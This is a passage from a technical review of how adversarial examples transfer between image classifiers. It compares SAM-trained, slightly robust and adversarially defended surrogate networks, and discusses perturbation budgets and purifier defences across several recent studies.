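| Skip Gradient Method (SGM) | 29.3% | 51.5% |
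| Ghost Networks | 27.8% | 52.8% |
| LGV | 53.5% | 54.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 26.8% | 59.6% |
| DI | 47.0% | 72.5% |

SGM adds more than 11 points to the plain attack on the ordinary network but fewer than 3 on the SAM network. The gains from Ghost Networks and LGV also shrink, while those from momentum and random resizing mostly remain. SAM training may therefore remove much of what SGM corrects. This would fit the idea that the gradient through an ordinary network's residual modules is specific to that network, and that SAM makes the gradient less specific.

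The choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of attack. At 8/255, MI-FGSM on the SAM network succeeded on 78.3% of images, while LGV, the best of the nine attacks that Gubri's team ran on the ordinary network, succeeded on 72.1%. In the 2026 transfer benchmark, DRA's fine-tuned surrogate also outperformed the methods that only change the backward pass.

### Slightly robust surrogates

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon followed their entanglement account later in 2021 with a larger test of robust surrogates. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* used ResNet-50s adversarially trained with different $L_2$ budgets and concentrated on targeted attacks, which need the target model to respond to the perturbation as the surrogate does, not merely to make a mistake. The attack ran for 300 steps at 16/255 on 1,000 images, with momentum, random resizing and smoothed gradients.

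| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A training budget of 0.1 was about the best for every convolutional target, while transformers needed a more robust surrogate. Against convolutional networks that were themselves adversarially trained with an $L_2$ budget of 3, success kept rising substantially as the surrogate became more robust. How robust the surrogate should be therefore depends on the target.

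Springer and colleagues suspect that a very robust surrogate does not use many of the non-robust features that ordinary targets use, so an attack on it does not change those features. To investigate, they altered one image until the surrogate's last hidden layer produced nearly the same output for it as for a second image, then measured how similar the two images were in the target's last hidden layer. With ResNet50V2 as the target, average cosine similarity was 0.28 for the ordinary surrogate, 0.51 for the surrogate with a training budget of 0.5, and 0.32 for the one with a budget of 5. With ViT as the target, the values were 0.07, 0.21 and 0.09.

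This supports the idea that slightly robust networks share features with many other networks, and that ordinary networks share fewer with each other. The changes in similarity are more informative than the absolute values, because CLIP already had a similarity of 0.53 with the ordinary surrogate even though targeted attacks from that surrogate almost never fooled it.

CLIP's resistance might come from its training, since it learns to match photographs with text descriptions instead of predicting ImageNet classes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), by Ang Li and colleagues, argues that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They found that non-robust features useful for supervised classification were much less useful for self-supervised methods, which learn without class labels, while robust features remained useful. CLIP may therefore lack many of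 the non-robust features that an ordinary ResNet-50 uses. But targeted attacks from the ordinary surrogate also fooled the supervised ViT only 3.9% of the time, so the difference in architecture could explain much of CLIP's resistance.

### Training budgets and attack budgets

Two larger comparisons of defended surrogates seem to reach opposite conclusions. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures. They used ordinary and adversarially trained versions of four of these as surrogates and tested transfer to both versions of eight larger architectures. Attacks from the adversarially trained surrogates transferred better on average to both kinds of target.

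Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks across 181 models. Attacks made on undefended surrogates worked much better against undefended targets, and attacks made on defended surrogates worked better against defended targets.

The table shows how many points of accuracy the targets lost. Awad's figures are clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack. The figures from Fenaux's team are averages over all nine attacks, and the defended rows use a surrogate of median robustness.

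| Surrogate and target | Awad, ImageNet | Fenaux, CIFAR-10 | Fenaux, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to ordinary | 45.4 | 71.4 | 33.2 |
| Defended to ordinary | 51.7 | 20.9 | 8.2 |
| Ordinary to defended | 16.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Defended to defended | 51.2 | 9.0 | 4.2 |

The studies agree about defended targets but disagree about ordinary ones, probably because their perturbation budgets differ. Awad and colleagues trained their networks to resist changes of 2/255 and attacked with 16/255, eight times as much. Fenaux and colleagues attacked at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, the budgets at which RobustBench, their source of defended models, tests robustness. An attack has little to exploit in features that remain reliable at its full budget. Awad's surrogates are closer to Springer's slightly robust networks, which were also trained with budgets far below the attack's.

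Results with LGV give further evidence that strong defences remove features an attacker needs. LGV was the exception in the experiments by Fenaux and colleagues because it continues to train the surrogate without the defence. From the most robust of their three main CIFAR-10 surrogates, LGV raised the error of ordinary targets by 89.5 points, while AutoAttack raised it by 13.7. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the further training makes the surrogate less robust. It may also let the surrogate relearn non-robust features that ordinary targets use.

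In Awad's results, the advantage of an adversarially trained surrogate depends on how closely it is related to the target. Adversarially trained surrogates did better than ordinary ones in 27 of the 32 pairings with ordinary targets. Three of the five exceptions paired models from the same family: DenseNet121 with DenseNet201, EfficientNet-B0 with EfficientNet-B7, and ViT-Tiny with ViT-Base. Close relatives may share enough non-robust features for an ordinary surrogate to work best, while unrelated architectures share mainly the larger patterns. If so, Ilyas's explanation would be most accurate for similar networks.

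Differences in training could also account for some of Awad's six-point average gain against ordinary targets. The ordinary networks used pretrained weights from the machine-learning library TensorFlow, while Awad and colleagues trained the defended ones themselves. They also used early stopping for the defended convolutional networks, and early stopping can improve transfer even without adversarial training.

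Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether a defended surrogate's robustness was related to how well its attacks transferred. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under white-box AutoAttack, chose one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used these ten to attack the other defended models. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack.

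They conclude that robustness is not a significant factor, but ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, because a correlation across ten has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The surrogates also used different architectures and defences, which could hide an effect of robustness. Springer's team varied the training budget of one architecture and found a peak, which a simple correlation can miss, so the two results do not contradict each other.

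### Distortion or a shared weakness

High success at 16/255 may not require shared features. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, point out that a large untargeted perturbation can damage the image enough to confuse many networks, even if they share no particular weakness. They recommend using either untargeted attacks at 4/255 or targeted attacks at 16/255, and testing only on images that every network classifies correctly before the attack. Targeted attacks at 4/255 are too strict a test because most of them almost never succeed.

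By these standards, the gains that Springer and colleagues found in targeted attacks are better evidence of shared features than Awad's untargeted ones. Perturbations made on an adversarially trained network might affect larger parts of the object and so damage the image more generally. Gubri's SAM results hold at 4/255 and even 2/255, so general damage is unlikely to explain them.

Hanrui Wang and colleagues also used a simple attack, ordinary PGD for classifiers, so that they could attribute transfer to the networks rather than to a clever method. The attack transferred weakly between a robust and a non-robust network with the same architecture, but could transfer better between robust networks with different architectures. This agrees with the other studies' results for defended targets and shows that similarity in training can matter more than similarity in architecture.

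Their most striking result concerns purifiers, defences that clean an image before a classifier sees it. Attacks made through one purifier succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. But the surrogate and target used the same classifier, so the attacker had full access to half of the system. Hanrui Wang and colleagues reply that sharing a classifier does not guarantee transfer, since attacks made through weak purifiers did poorly against stronger ones. Repeating the test with a different classifier in the target would show how much of the 80.4% depends on that access.
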